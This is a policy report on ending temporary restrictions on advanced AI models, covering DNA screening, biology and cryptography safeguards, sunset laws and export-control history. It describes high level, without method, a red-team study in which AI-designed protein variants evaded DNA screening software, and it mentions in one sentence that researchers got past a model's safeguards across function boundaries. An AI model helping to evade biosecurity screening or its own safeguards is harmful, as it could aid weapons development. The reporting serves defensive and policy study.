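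Most of the time spent on the COVID-19 vaccines went to testing and distribution. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the American company Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. British and American regulators authorized the first vaccines in December, after trials in tens of thousands of people. About half of the world's population had received a first dose by late 2021. This was unusually fast, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. A better AI model could have saved only a few days at the design stage. It might help researchers choose candidates that are more likely to pass a trial, but they would still have to wait to see which participants fell ill.

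A head start also helps less in biology. A software company with early access to a hacking model can look for flaws and fix them before attackers find them, but a vaccine maker can't use early access to a biology model to prepare for every pathogen the model might help someone create. Even at the speed of 2020 and 2021, the defense time, D, for a new vaccine would be close to two years. If attackers caught up after five months, as open models roughly did with Mythos Preview, a restriction would cover less than a quarter of that time.

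### The patch for DNA screening

One biological defense, the screening of DNA orders, does resemble software. Scientists usually order the genes they need from companies, many of which use a program to check each order for similarities to known toxins and pathogens. In the fall of 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, began to worry that AI protein design tools could defeat this check, according to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*. A protein is a chain of amino acids, encoded in DNA, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. A design tool can propose a different chain that should fold into nearly the same shape, which Microsoft compares to paraphrasing a sentence.

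In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues used open-source tools to generate thousands of altered versions of dangerous proteins. They then worked with DNA companies and makers of screening software to see which ones the software would catch. The software missed thousands of them. The test took place entirely on computers, without making any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

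The team kept its finding confidential and borrowed procedures that computer security teams use for newly discovered flaws. Developing a patch and distributing it to DNA companies worldwide took 10 months, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The patched programs still missed about 3% of the altered proteins that the researchers thought most likely to work. Ten months is longer than the two to six months that a well-staffed software vendor might need to deal with a model like Mythos Preview, even though this fix was also software and relatively few companies had to install it.

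A patch has no effect on DNA orders placed with companies that don't screen. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* argues that cost and complexity have deterred governments from acting together on screening. Some governments are reluctant to put their companies at a disadvantage by requiring checks that competitors abroad can skip. The paper describes free, automated screening software that could weaken this objection.

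Restricting access to commercial AI models could not have given the defenders those 10 months, because anyone could already download the design tools. Secrecy about the weakness protected them, and most of it ended in October 2025, once the patch was out. Unlike the 2026 restrictions on AI models, the secrecy ended because defenders had finished preparing. The decision to end it was much easier, though, because the team had one known weakness to fix, while a general biology model could help with many kinds of attack that have no patch.

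### Do newer design models reopen the gap?

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested four patched screening programs on a harder version of the problem in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (July 2026). Two did well without further changes, and the makers of the other two improved their results by upgrading them. The researchers concluded that patched screening is effective against widely used design tools. They also cited a laboratory study of harmless proteins, which suggested that those tools may be unable to change a protein enough to escape patched screening while keeping it working.

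This is reassuring about the patch, but it is weaker evidence about newer AI, because the altered proteins in the July test came from the original study and included no designs by models released since that study. Wittmann and colleagues warn that present screening will fail if design tools become able to make working proteins that barely resemble natural ones. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* predicts that screening will keep the most dangerous pathogens out of most people's hands for many years, but that protein design will gradually undermine it.

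Screening programs could instead try to predict what a protein does. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible because working proteins must obey physical and chemical constraints, which a model can learn. It proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case, and then moving on to the more complicated ways pathogens cause disease. According to Wittmann and colleagues, no such program was ready for use as of July. Researchers know which defense they will need next and have started work on it before the threat has fully arrived, as Toner wanted defenders to do with an adaptation buffer.

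On November 24, 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, work that normally requires specialized models. Laboratory tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* found evidence that the designs bound to all five of their targets. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in the first experiment, 35 of the 322 small proteins tested from GPT-6.2's designs attached to their intended target. That 11% success rate compares with the 19% originally reported for RFdiffusion, a specialized design model. Specialized models supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test.

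The second experiment is closer to the screening problem, because its goal was to change a protein's sequence while preserving its function. The model redesigned the binding parts of six small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70%) still attached to their targets. In a similar test with pieces of five antibody drugs, 66% did. But the model rewrote only parts of these proteins, and the results don't show whether screening software would recognize a dangerous protein altered in the same way.

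So the November results probably don't reopen the gap by themselves, but they suggest that the tools will keep improving. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, OpenAI's latest internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. A general-purpose model could also let people with less training do this work. But OpenAI can refuse requests to its own models, which nobody can do with a downloaded design tool. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, found no clear jump in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological abilities. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also found that the versions with their normal safeguards refused every request to help get around DNA screening.

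The same skill has defensive uses. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* notes that researchers have designed proteins that attach to the viruses behind flu and COVID-19, which could lead to treatments. Other designed proteins could capture a pathogen from a sample and make it easier to detect. Any treatment would still have to go through clinical trials, so here too AI speeds up the design stage, which was already fast.

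### Has any developer lifted its biology safeguards?

Anthropic introduced its stronger safeguards against biological and similar weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). They were meant to make the model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. Anthropic had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed them, but its own rules required them unless it could show that the model was far enough below the danger level. OpenAI announced layered biology safeguards the next month in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025).

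By early December 2026, public users of both companies' best models had therefore faced such limits for about a year and a half. Neither company has removed them, though Anthropic has changed how much they block. It used broader biology filters for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, then cut blocks by about 85% in August because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. Fable 5 still would not help with dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also applied the broader safeguards to Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and it still described its biology safeguards as strong when it released Fable 5.2 in November.

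Professional biologists have gained more than the public. Anthropic recently expanded its program for vetted researchers in the life sciences. OpenAI said it would reserve GPT-5.6's most sensitive biological abilities for trusted defenders. It also has a model for biologists, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, which it trained not to refuse sophisticated questions. OpenAI says the main safeguard on that model is control over who can use it.

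New generations of models may not be what kept these limits in force, although the limits have outlasted many generations, as the treadmill would predict. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 uses two danger levels for chemical and biological weapons. At the lower level, a model could help someone make a known weapon, and at the higher level a new one. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached only the lower level, and found that it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. These results and SecureBio's finding about GPT-6.2 Astra suggest that generations that open new biological offense windows arrive much less often than new models do, so T, the time between such generations, is probably longer in biology than in hacking.

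A longer T doesn't help much when D is so long. Suppose a new biological danger appeared only once every five years, but preparing for each one took ten. A restriction would always be in force, and the first alone would last a decade. Restrictions in biology can therefore be nearly permanent even without rapid AI progress, if each one stays in force until defenses are ready.

It is less clear how much protection the oldest limits still provide. If open models trail by about as much in biology as in hacking, they would have passed Opus 4's level long before the end of 2026. Laboratory skill and access to materials may matter more in biology than in hacking, so a good model alone may not be enough for an attack. That weakens the case for a strict limit, but a limit might still delay people who have the skill and materials and lack only the advice.

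### Defenses that work against any pathogen

A vaccine for one virus is like a patch for one bug. Some other defenses work even when nobody knows what the pathogen is or which AI model helped make it. They resemble Firefox's sandbox, which limits the damage from undiscovered flaws. Toner's suggestions included protective equipment, disease monitoring, drugs that work against many viruses, and factories that can quickly expand production of a new vaccine.

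Most of the technology already exists, but few people are using it on the necessary scale.

| Defense | How far along it is | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Respirators and other protective equipment | Ready to use | Too few in stock, and people have to wear them |
| Filters, ventilation and germicidal light | Filters and ventilation are ready; evidence on newer lamps is still limited | Cost of refitting buildings |
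| Broad-spectrum antiviral drugs | A few exist, with limited effect | Research and clinical trials |
| Wastewater monitoring | Routine for some known viruses; small programs look for unknown ones | Cost of sequencing, and deciding when to raise an alarm |

Protective equipment is the easiest of these to buy in advance. In March 2020, US health officials said that the national stockpile held about 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that medical workers would need in a severe year-long pandemic. A government could fix that shortage with money and a few years of steady orders. It could buy fewer masks if it stocked reusable respirators, since one can last for months.

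Cleaner air protects even people who take no precautions. In 2023, ASHRAE, an American society of building engineers, published a standard for reducing the spread of infections through indoor air, but builders have to follow it only where local rules require it. Far-ultraviolet (far-UVC) lamps can kill germs while people are in the room. They have worked well in test chambers, but there is much less evidence on how many infections they prevent in ordinary buildings.

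Drugs are further behind. Doctors can treat many bacterial infections before identifying the bacterium, but no antiviral works nearly as broadly. Viruses use their hosts' cells to reproduce, which leaves drug makers fewer targets that many viruses share. Researchers have sought a universal flu vaccine, another of Toner's examples, for many years.

Wastewater monitoring can give early warning of an outbreak, but the warning is useful mainly if respirators and treatments are ready to send out. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention started a national program in 2020, and most of its testing is for viruses on a list. To catch an unknown virus, a laboratory has to sequence all the genetic material in a sample and look for something unusual that is becoming more common. This costs more and works best once a fair number of people are infected.

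Combining imperfect defenses can stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person infects three others on average. If cleaner air halves that number and respirators halve it again, each person infects 0.75 others and the outbreak shrinks. For measles, the usual estimate is that each person infects 12 to 18 others. The same measures would reduce that to 3 to 4.5, so the disease would keep spreading. The calculation also assumes that nearly everyone has the equipment and uses it. Cleaner air also wouldn't protect people from a toxin in food.

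If governments built up these defenses, they could probably justify looser limits on AI models, because an attack would do less harm and a new model generation would not make the equipment obsolete. The case for removing the limits altogether is weaker. Officials can tolerate some successful software attacks while the last patches go out, but a single release of a contagious pathogen could kill millions of people, so they would want much stronger protection before they considered the defenses complete. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend starting early on DNA screening, disease monitoring and stockpiles for this reason. They expect long delays to become normal if the government relies only on approving models before release.

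### Encryption has a remedy, but replacing it is slow

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that tests of their unreleased models had separately exposed weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that internet security depends on. Because the problem lies in the mathematics behind those methods, correcting a line of code won't solve it. The companies said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public. They had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods.

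Cryptography, unlike biology, already has a remedy. Post-quantum cryptography uses mathematical problems that should be hard even for a future quantum computer, and the companies say the new standards don't share the weaknesses. NIST published the first of these standards in 2024, after eight years of work. Cryptographers were preparing for quantum computers, but their work also helps against the weaknesses AI found. If AI had found them in 2018, defenders would have had to choose between flawed algorithms and replacements that few people had tested.

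The old algorithms still have to be replaced. Two computers can use a new algorithm only if both support it, and encryption is built into browsers, payment cards, cars and factory equipment. In 2024, NIST proposed retiring the most widely used older algorithms completely by 2035. On December 2, 2026, three days before the companies described their findings, the US government urged organizations to move faster. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

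Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several years to switch their own systems, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems. The technical work was much the same before and after the discovery, so the new schedule shows how much D depends on effort. But both companies have skilled engineers, plenty of money and modern systems that they control. A hospital whose scanners use old encryption has to wait for the manufacturer to update them, and may have to buy new ones.

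Outsiders cannot reliably estimate L, the time until attackers catch up, because the companies are also withholding exactly when they made the discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too. The joint statement points out that not all research labs are American. If attackers needed a year and a bank needed four, the bank would be exposed for three years, even if the two companies kept their methods secret.

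Some harm could also continue after the switch to a new algorithm. A spy agency can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. If the weaknesses allow decryption, changing the algorithm in 2027 won't protect a medical record or diplomatic cable that somebody intercepted in 2026. Information that has to stay secret for decades would remain at risk for that whole time.

#### Will the replacements last?

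The case for a clear end point is weaker if AI can break the new algorithms too. In July 2026, researchers used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) also reported a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared secret key. Neither attack affected any system in use.

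HAWK was only a candidate, and cryptographers test candidates to reject weak ones before anyone depends on them. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is already moving to new algorithms. In the best case, the new algorithms that survive will deserve more confidence than the old ones did. The exception he gave was that AI might solve all the hard problems this kind of cryptography relies on. NIST has hedged against a smaller failure by choosing backup algorithms based on different mathematics.

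The December announcement also led to two restrictions that could end at very different times. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods but could publish them once almost nobody uses the vulnerable algorithms, much as Wittmann and colleagues published after the DNA screening patch went out. The companies are also strengthening their models' safeguards so that users can't get help developing new attacks on widely used cryptography. This second restriction has no natural end, because the post-quantum replacements will be widely used in a few years and it would then protect them too.

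Restricting AI help could also slow down defenders. In the joint statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Independent researchers are among those who test new algorithms, and they may need the same AI help that the safeguards are meant to block.

#### How would anyone know that the work was finished?

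| | Software flaws | Vulnerable encryption | Engineered pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy | A patch for each flaw | New algorithms, already standardized | Several partial defenses |
| Slowest step | Installing patches | Replacing old equipment | Trials, manufacturing and refitting buildings |
| Sign that the work is finished | Users have patched most serious flaws | The old algorithms are out of use | No agreed measure |
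| Danger that remains | Flaws that later models find | Recorded messages and attacks on the new algorithms | Pathogens that get past the defenses |

Encryption has the clearest endpoint of the three. Internet companies can measure how many connections use the new algorithms, and a bank can list the machines that still depend on the old ones. Officials might disagree about whether 95% is enough, but they could check the figure. A health department can also count respirators and monitoring sites, but nobody has agreed on how many it would need before an AI company could safely answer the public's questions about dangerous viruses.

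## Can a temporary restriction be written so that it ends?

A bank can count the machines that still use old encryption, but the count will not end a restriction unless a rule ties the restriction to that count. The access limits of 2026 came without such rules. Lawmakers have written temporary restrictions for centuries, and their record helps explain why temporary ones last and what can end them.

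### Why temporary rules outlast their purpose

In 1789, members of the first US Congress argued over whether a law taxing imports should expire on a set date. Some thought this unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry replied that the president or a single house could block the repeal. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, agrees that blocking a repeal is almost certainly easier than passing a new law. A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless it is renewed, so the rule's supporters lose this advantage and have to win a vote to keep the rule.

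A company can lift a restriction on its own model without a vote, but that restriction also stays in force by default until someone decides to lift it.

Officials also have more to fear from lifting a restriction than from keeping it. An official who releases an AI model will be blamed if criminals use it to shut down a hospital a week later, but hardly anyone will notice if keeping it restricted prevents an independent researcher from finding a flaw. In November 2026, three senior US officials asked Congress to restore a lapsed surveillance law and warned that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They may have been right, but the people such a law harms can rarely point to anything as vivid.

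The people who run a restriction often also judge whether it is still necessary. The director of the NSA decides which models fall under the June 2 executive order. Anthropic and OpenAI decide when to lift their own restrictions, although both sell access to the restricted tiers.

These three causes would keep almost any rule in force. AI adds a fourth, because a new model can create a new reason for a restriction just as the old reason stops applying.

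### Three laws with expiry dates

The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, gave investigators new surveillance powers and set many of them to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended these powers briefly, then made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. It kept renewing the rest until March 2020, when the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on terms and the last three powers on that schedule lapsed. Agents could still use them in investigations that had already begun.

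The federal ban on certain assault weapons ended on schedule. Congress passed it in 1994 with a ten-year limit. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to extend it, but the bill carrying the extension failed, and the ban expired that September. If the ban had been permanent, its opponents would have needed to pass a repeal through the same Senate that had voted to extend it.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Congress created it in 2008 and renewed it three times. In April 2026 it extended the deadline by 10 days and then by 45, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The law lapsed on June 12, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) expected this to be its first meaningful lapse.

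Collection continued after the law lapsed. In March, a secret court had approved the program for a year, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders stay valid until they expire. The agencies can therefore keep collecting until March 17, 2027, nine months after the law ended. Before the lapse, two senior senators had also urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

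Supporters are now trying to bring the law back. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew it before the new Congress arrives. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to put the renewal into the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. As of November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to include it.

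None of these laws lapsed because anyone found that the danger had passed. Democrats blocked the June extension of Section 702 because they objected to the acting intelligence director, according to Bloomberg Law's *Can the US Block Terror Plots With Lapsed Spy Power* (2026). Renewal under a sunset clause depends on whether supporters can still assemble a majority, which may have little to do with whether the rule is still useful.

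Deadlines can still improve a rule even when it is renewed. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it wrote into law the FBI's procedures for approving searches of Americans' data. The FBI made 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The renewal can't explain the whole drop, since the FBI already had internal procedures, but it made those procedures harder to abandon.

### Do sunset clauses lead to better decisions?

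Gersen thinks temporary laws often suit newly recognized risks. Legislators know little at first, and people tend to overestimate a danger that is recent and easy to picture. If the law expires in a few years, legislators can decide again when they know more and are calmer. But he cautions that they may examine a bill less carefully because it is temporary.

His argument assumes that people learn faster than the risk changes. That was plausible for many of the risks legislators faced in the past. With AI, officials may spend six months learning what one model can do and then face a renewal vote the week a stronger one comes out. Much of what they learned about defense will still be useful, but the new model will bring new fear and uncertainty.

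Kysar (2011) is more skeptical, arguing that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The oldest American example offers some support for both sides. The Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended this rule because it would force a regular public debate. Congress has had that debate ever since and has always approved the funding, which shows that a renewal requirement can guarantee a decision without guaranteeing that the measure will end.

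*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends less on the temporary rule than on whether key legislators could accept what would apply without it. Without Section 702, agencies would generally have to show a court probable cause for each target, which intelligence officials are unlikely to accept for a program that had almost 350,000 targets in 2025. An AI limit would be easier to end if acceptable protections remained afterward, such as monitoring for obvious attacks and laws against hacking. If the only alternative is a model with no safeguards, officials will probably renew the limit.

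Jones and Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, found the most consistent gains in US states from sunsets that apply to whole agencies. Sunsets on individual rules helped only if they brought serious review and the rule really lapsed when nobody acted. Otherwise the dates became "symbolic deadlines". This is a reason to put an expiry date on the office that reviews AI models as well as on each restriction, though a national security agency is very different from a state licensing board.

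### How export limits kept up with faster computers

The closest parallel to limits on frontier AI is probably the US system for controlling exports of fast computers, which were useful for both weather forecasting and nuclear weapons design. The government measured their speed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, and required a license to export any machine above a set speed. Because computers kept improving, it had to keep raising that threshold. The figures below come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) and *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

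| Date | License required above (MTOPS) | Exports covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | General level |
| 1994 | 1,500 | General level |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) | Countries such as China and Russia |
| Announced July 1999 | 12,300 (6,500 for military buyers) | Same countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Same countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Same countries |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | Same countries |

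From 1996 to 2002, the licensing threshold for computers sold to civilian buyers in countries like China rose 27-fold, doubling about every 16 months. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many would have needed a license under the 1996 rule. Each machine could eventually be exported without a license, while the most powerful ones stayed under control. In AI terms, this was a frontier restriction that kept lifting for older abilities.

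A president had to decide on each release, and from late 1997 a law required a report to Congress justifying it. The report had to cover whether other countries could supply similar machines, what military uses the released machines might have, and how those uses would affect US security. The law therefore put the burden of proof on those who wanted to loosen the limit. It also imposed a six-month wait before some changes took effect. That delay is tolerable when the technology doubles every 16 months. For AI, where open models caught up with Mythos Preview in five to eight months, a six-month wait could keep a limit in force long after it had stopped working.

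The measure itself became outdated. By 1999, engineers had linked ordinary computers into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, and one such cluster was running at a research center in India. A year later, the limit for a single machine was 28,000 MTOPS. GAO called the system ineffective because it controlled only single machines, and criticized the president's reports for ignoring clusters.

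Some increases may still have been harmful. In *Export Controls* (2002), GAO objected that the jump to 190,000 would let countries buy machines they had found difficult to build themselves. McLoughlin and Fergusson mention reports that a new Intel chip had prompted the change, since a popular server with 32 of those chips reached exactly that level, so the government may have been responding to the market as much as to the danger.

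The United States and Japan first agreed to coordinate their supercomputer sales in 1984. In January 2001, President Clinton said he favored ending export controls on high-performance computers because no meaningful standard was left, but he kept them because the law required it. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing those requirements. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) shows that the controls continued and that by 2006 the government had switched to a new unit, weighted teraflops.

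So a moving threshold can reliably lift restrictions on older technology without ever ending the system of restrictions. That may still be a good arrangement for AI users, who would at least know that they will later get access to the abilities restricted today. The parallel is limited, though, because export controls on computers didn't restrict American buyers, while most limits on AI access also apply to Americans.

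### Seven ways to write an end into an AI limit

Most of the restrictions of 2026 were company policies. A legislature could hardly order a company to sell a product that the company considers dangerous, so the condition for ending a company's restriction would have to be a public promise or part of an agreement with the government. A government restriction could state the condition in its own text. Several of the designs below build on existing rules or proposals, and those without a cited source are this report's own suggestions.

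#### A fixed date

A restriction could end after six months unless the officials who want to keep it publish evidence that it is still necessary. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan give a reason to put the burden of proof on those officials. They argue that a government action needs a stronger justification the more of three features it has: it anticipates harm that hasn't happened, it restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of making law. The June export controls on Fable 5 arguably had all three.

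A temporary restriction's expiry date has to be close. Gersen points out that people treat a law with a distant expiry date as if it were permanent. If a new model arrives every three months, eight will arrive during a two-year restriction.

Officials could get around the end date with a string of short extensions, as Congress did in April, or let the restriction lapse and impose another under a different legal power. A cap on the total time the restriction can last under all legal powers would prevent both. The cap should also apply to orders and licenses issued before the deadline. Otherwise, they could keep the restriction in force for months without renewal, as has happened with Section 702.

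None of this stops the next restriction from starting before the last one ends.

#### Expiry when an open model catches up

A limit could also end as soon as anyone can download a model with the same ability. The United States has come close to such a rule. In January 2025, the Commerce Department announced export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The controls exempted published open-weight models. They covered some models that developers built by giving open models a lot of extra training, but the allowance for extra training could rise as more advanced open models came out, according to *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The rule is now defunct, as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* notes, so nobody learned how well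 tying the controls to open models worked.

People would argue over what counts as an equivalent, as they did with computers. A Stanford study of what foreign suppliers could offer helped persuade the government to loosen its export limits in 1996. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony based on a 1998 investigation, later concluded that countries such as China could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers. By then the higher limits had been in force for two years.

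For Mythos Preview, a test of writing exploits would have ended the restriction about three months earlier than a test of attacking whole networks. A developer that wanted to keep its restriction in place could always propose a harder test. The rule should therefore name the test and the passing score on the day the restriction begins, and let any one of several outside testers trigger its end.

The test should also cover weaker models in good harnesses, or officials will repeat the mistake with clusters.

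This design works well with frequent new models, because the restriction on each one ends when an open equivalent appears. But it doesn't account for slower defenders, such as hospitals. It could also tempt a government to extend the restriction to open models, so that no equivalent appears and the end condition is never met.

#### Expiry when defenders have patched enough

Tying the end of a restriction to defenders' progress seems like the most natural design, since the restrictions exist to give defenders time. Its main weakness is that reports of new flaws can outpace patches, so the restriction might never end. Suppose a restriction on Mythos Preview ended when maintainers had patched 90% of the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects. Between May 22 and November 2, reports grew by about 650 a month and patches by about 99. The share patched doubled to 12%, but at those rates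 it could never exceed about 15%.

Freezing the list would help set an end date for the restriction, though patching would still be slow. Maintainers would have to patch 1,436 of the 1,596 flaws on the May list to reach 90%. If they directed all their patches at that list, at the same pace, they would finish around July 2027. Leaving out duplicates and trivial bugs would let them finish sooner.

If a restriction ends once a set share of critical systems is patched, the definition of "patched" matters as much as the share. Published fixes are easy to count, but installations are harder to measure outside large companies and government networks. A software maker that wants to keep a hacking model from the public could also delay its own patches, and an official could prolong the restriction by adding industries that are slow to patch to the list of critical systems.

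A frozen list of flaws doesn't change when a new model arrives, because flaws found later go on a later list. The restriction still needs a final date in case the slowest projects never finish their fixes. This design may be most useful for ending a restriction early, once well-staffed vendors have finished theirs.

#### Release by function

Anthropic and OpenAI already release some functions while restricting others, and a company could do this on a schedule. It might release scanning after one month, patch writing after two, and reproducing known flaws after four, leaving only building full attacks restricted.

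Congress once narrowed a law on dangerous information in a similar way. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first version of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime.

Users can get around the boundaries between functions, as Amazon's researchers showed when they got past Fable 5's safeguards. A company could also open the harmless functions, announce that the restriction was over, and keep the valuable ones for paying customers indefinitely. Each function therefore needs its own end date.

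New models cause less disruption under this design than under a restriction on the whole model, because most users can use each one from the first day. The company might never release the last function. That could be defensible for an ability such as building complete attacks, but the company should announce it as a permanent ban.

#### An independent judge

The decision to keep a limit could go to someone other than the developer or agency that imposed it. Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier have proposed voluntary reviews of new models through CAISI, the government's AI testing center. Leicht and Phillips-Robins support the idea because CAISI has more AI expertise than most agencies. Those reviews would come before release, but the same testers could examine a limit later. CAISI could supply evidence, but it would be a poor judge of its own department's decisions, since it is part of the Commerce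 Department, which imposed the June controls on Anthropic.

Independent review is not enough to ensure that a temporary restriction ends. The court that oversees Section 702 surveillance examined each year whether the government's procedures met the legal requirements, and it could demand changes, but it did not decide whether the country still needed the program. Whoever reviews AI limits would have to decide whether each limit was still needed, and the limit would end by default if the evidence fell short.

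Whoever reviews a restriction also needs the power to decide whether it ends. GAO found several times that presidents had not properly justified their changes to the computer limits. It suggested that Congress insist on full compliance before any further change, but GAO's records list that suggestion as not implemented. Acting on GAO's criticism would also have slowed the loosening of those limits. An independent reviewer of AI models might be just as cautious, especially if the public would blame the reviewer for an attack.

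Reviews are hard to finish in time when new models come every few months. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that neither the government nor outside testers can yet evaluate models at scale before release. If whoever judges the models took four months over each one, the review would itself become a restriction. A 30-day deadline, after which the limit lapsed, would prevent that but might force hasty decisions.

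#### New evidence for each new model

Under this rule, the developer or the government would have to show that a new model could do something dangerous that earlier models could not. The new limit would cover only that ability, and nobody could use the new model as a reason to extend a limit on an old one.

This design addresses the treadmill more directly than any other. In the earlier example, restricting only the models that opened new offense windows raised the free share from 13.5% to 61%. The rule would also have required Anthropic to explain why it still withholds Mythos Preview's hacking skills now that open models have comparable ones.

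A requirement for new evidence would be easy to evade if any improvement counted, because nearly every new model scores higher on something. A useful standard would require a new kind of capability, such as completing an attack no earlier model could, or a large jump on a test officials had chosen beforehand. The jump in Firefox exploits from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview should clearly qualify, but the modest gain on ExploitBench from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 probably shouldn't.

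In practice, a developer can't easily set a new model's hacking ability to exactly last year's level. It could instead release the old model without the special limits, as exporters could sell last year's computer. That would take some computing power, and security teams would have to work with a weaker tool, but the public would get abilities that were no longer exceptional.

#### Slower releases

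The other designs change how a restriction ends. Slower progress would lengthen T, so new ones would start less often.

Postponing a launch doesn't achieve this by itself. It replaces one restriction with another, since the public can't use a model that its developer is holding back. Companies would have to develop dangerous abilities more slowly, or combine several steps into one release. Combining steps helps if defenders can prepare for two together faster than for one after the other. Suppose separate releases came every three months on average and each took six months to prepare for. Combining them in pairs would mean one release every six months. If each pair took nine months to prepare for, D/T would fall from 2 to 1.5 and the free share, with random arrivals, would rise from 13.5% to 22%. If each pair took twelve months, neither figure would change.

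Whether restrictions end also depends on when rival companies release their models. Suppose three companies each release a model every six months, and each release takes defenders four months of work. If the releases are evenly spaced, one arrives every two months and the restrictions never end. If all three arrive in the same month, and defenders can handle them together in the same four months, the restrictions lift for two months in every six. Defenders might not manage this, since the same maintainers would receive three sets of reports at once.

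Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that leading AI companies have suggested a coordinated slowdown but admit that none of them could bring it about alone. An agreement among competitors to delay products might also violate antitrust law. If only American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would start to catch up. A three-month pause could cut a five-month lead to two months, leaving defenders less time with each new model before attackers had it.

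Companies could also evade a slowdown by calling a major model a minor update, or by using it internally before releasing it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think some of the most serious future risks might come from internal use, which limits on release don't cover.

### How a combined rule would have worked in 2026

These designs have different enough weaknesses that a combination should work better than any one of them. This report suggests a limit on a stated ability that ends after six months, or earlier if an open model passes a test chosen at the start or if major vendors finish a fixed list of repairs. An independent judge could grant one three-month extension. Any limit on a later model would need its own evidence.

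If Anthropic had promised this in April, its limit on Mythos Preview would probably have ended in late August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. Mythos 5 was only modestly better, so it probably would not have qualified for a new limit. Mythos 5.2, which roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures at Mozilla, might have qualified in November. The public could have used Anthropic's best hacking tools for about ten weeks between those dates, depending on what Mythos 5.1 could do.

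OpenAI's Astra, which was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, would have justified a new limit in early August, several weeks before the limit on Mythos Preview ended. Some restriction would have been in force every day from April to December, even under a rule designed to prevent continuous restriction. But for about the last three months of that period, the public would have had the abilities that Anthropic withheld in April.
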